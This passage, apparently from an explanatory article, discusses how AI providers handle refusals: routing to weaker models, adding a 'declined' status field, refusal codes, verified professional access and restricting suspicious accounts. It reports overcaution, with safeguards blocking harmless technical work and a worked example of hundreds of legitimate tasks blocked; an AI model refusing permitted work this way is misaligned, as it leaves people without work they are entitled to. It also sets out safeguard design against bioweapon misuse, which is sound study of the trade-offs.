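Sending a request to a weaker model is less disruptive for the user than refusing it, because the user may still get an adequate answer. But a company could get uneven results if different models completed different parts of the same dataset. Users may also have to pay for blocked requests. With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic bills for some requests that its biology safeguards stop before the model has written anything. It says this policy is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks.

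### Giving the model a way to decline

If a strict format suppresses refusal, the simplest remedy is to let the model decline within that format. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that adding an option to refuse helped several models with multiple-choice questions. For a database record, a developer could add a status field with the values "complete", "information missing" and "declined". A program could then ask for the missing information but send a declined task to a person.

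Adding a field the model can use to decline takes little work because nobody has to retrain the model. Users could leave that field out, so the company that runs the model can provide a way to decline outside the user's format, as OpenAI does.

A safety check can use a similar signal. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* reports that Anthropic's service returns refusal codes that software can read. Developers still have to write programs that respond to these codes. In its developer guide, Anthropic recommends setting up the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 because harmless technical work sometimes triggers the safeguards.

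A way to decline could also make over-refusal more common, if the model starts choosing "declined" whenever a record contains an alarming word.

### Access for professionals

With verified access, a company loosens restrictions for people after checking who they are and why they need the material. A moderator might be allowed to use a model to label and translate threats, but not to write new ones. This approach is based on the assumptions that many of the requests models comply with are legitimate work, and that the text of a request often isn't enough to tell whether it is.

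Suppose the check exempts verified users, who submit 80,000 of the 99,900 legitimate tasks in the earlier invented example. The number of legitimate tasks it blocks then falls from 999 to 199. But if verified users also submit 20 of the 100 harmful tasks, the number of harmful tasks that get through rises from 5 to 24.

So the programme works well only if verification keeps out most people who would misuse it. Knowing a person's profession is not enough to tell whether they would. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the people in Anthropic's September 2026 case studies were working scientists. Anthropic had found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days, but could not be certain whether those involved intended harm.

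Companies can also vary access based on an account's past activity. Leong reports that Anthropic limited some suspicious accounts to older, less capable models. This harms a wrongly suspected scientist less than a ban would, but it still leaves them with a worse tool.

Permissions should also cover only the task the user needs them for. This would limit the damage if a verified user was dishonest or someone else got into the account. It would make the programme more expensive, because the company would have to review each kind of work and keep the permissions up to date. Small organisations and independent researchers might find it hardest to qualify, even when their work is legitimate.
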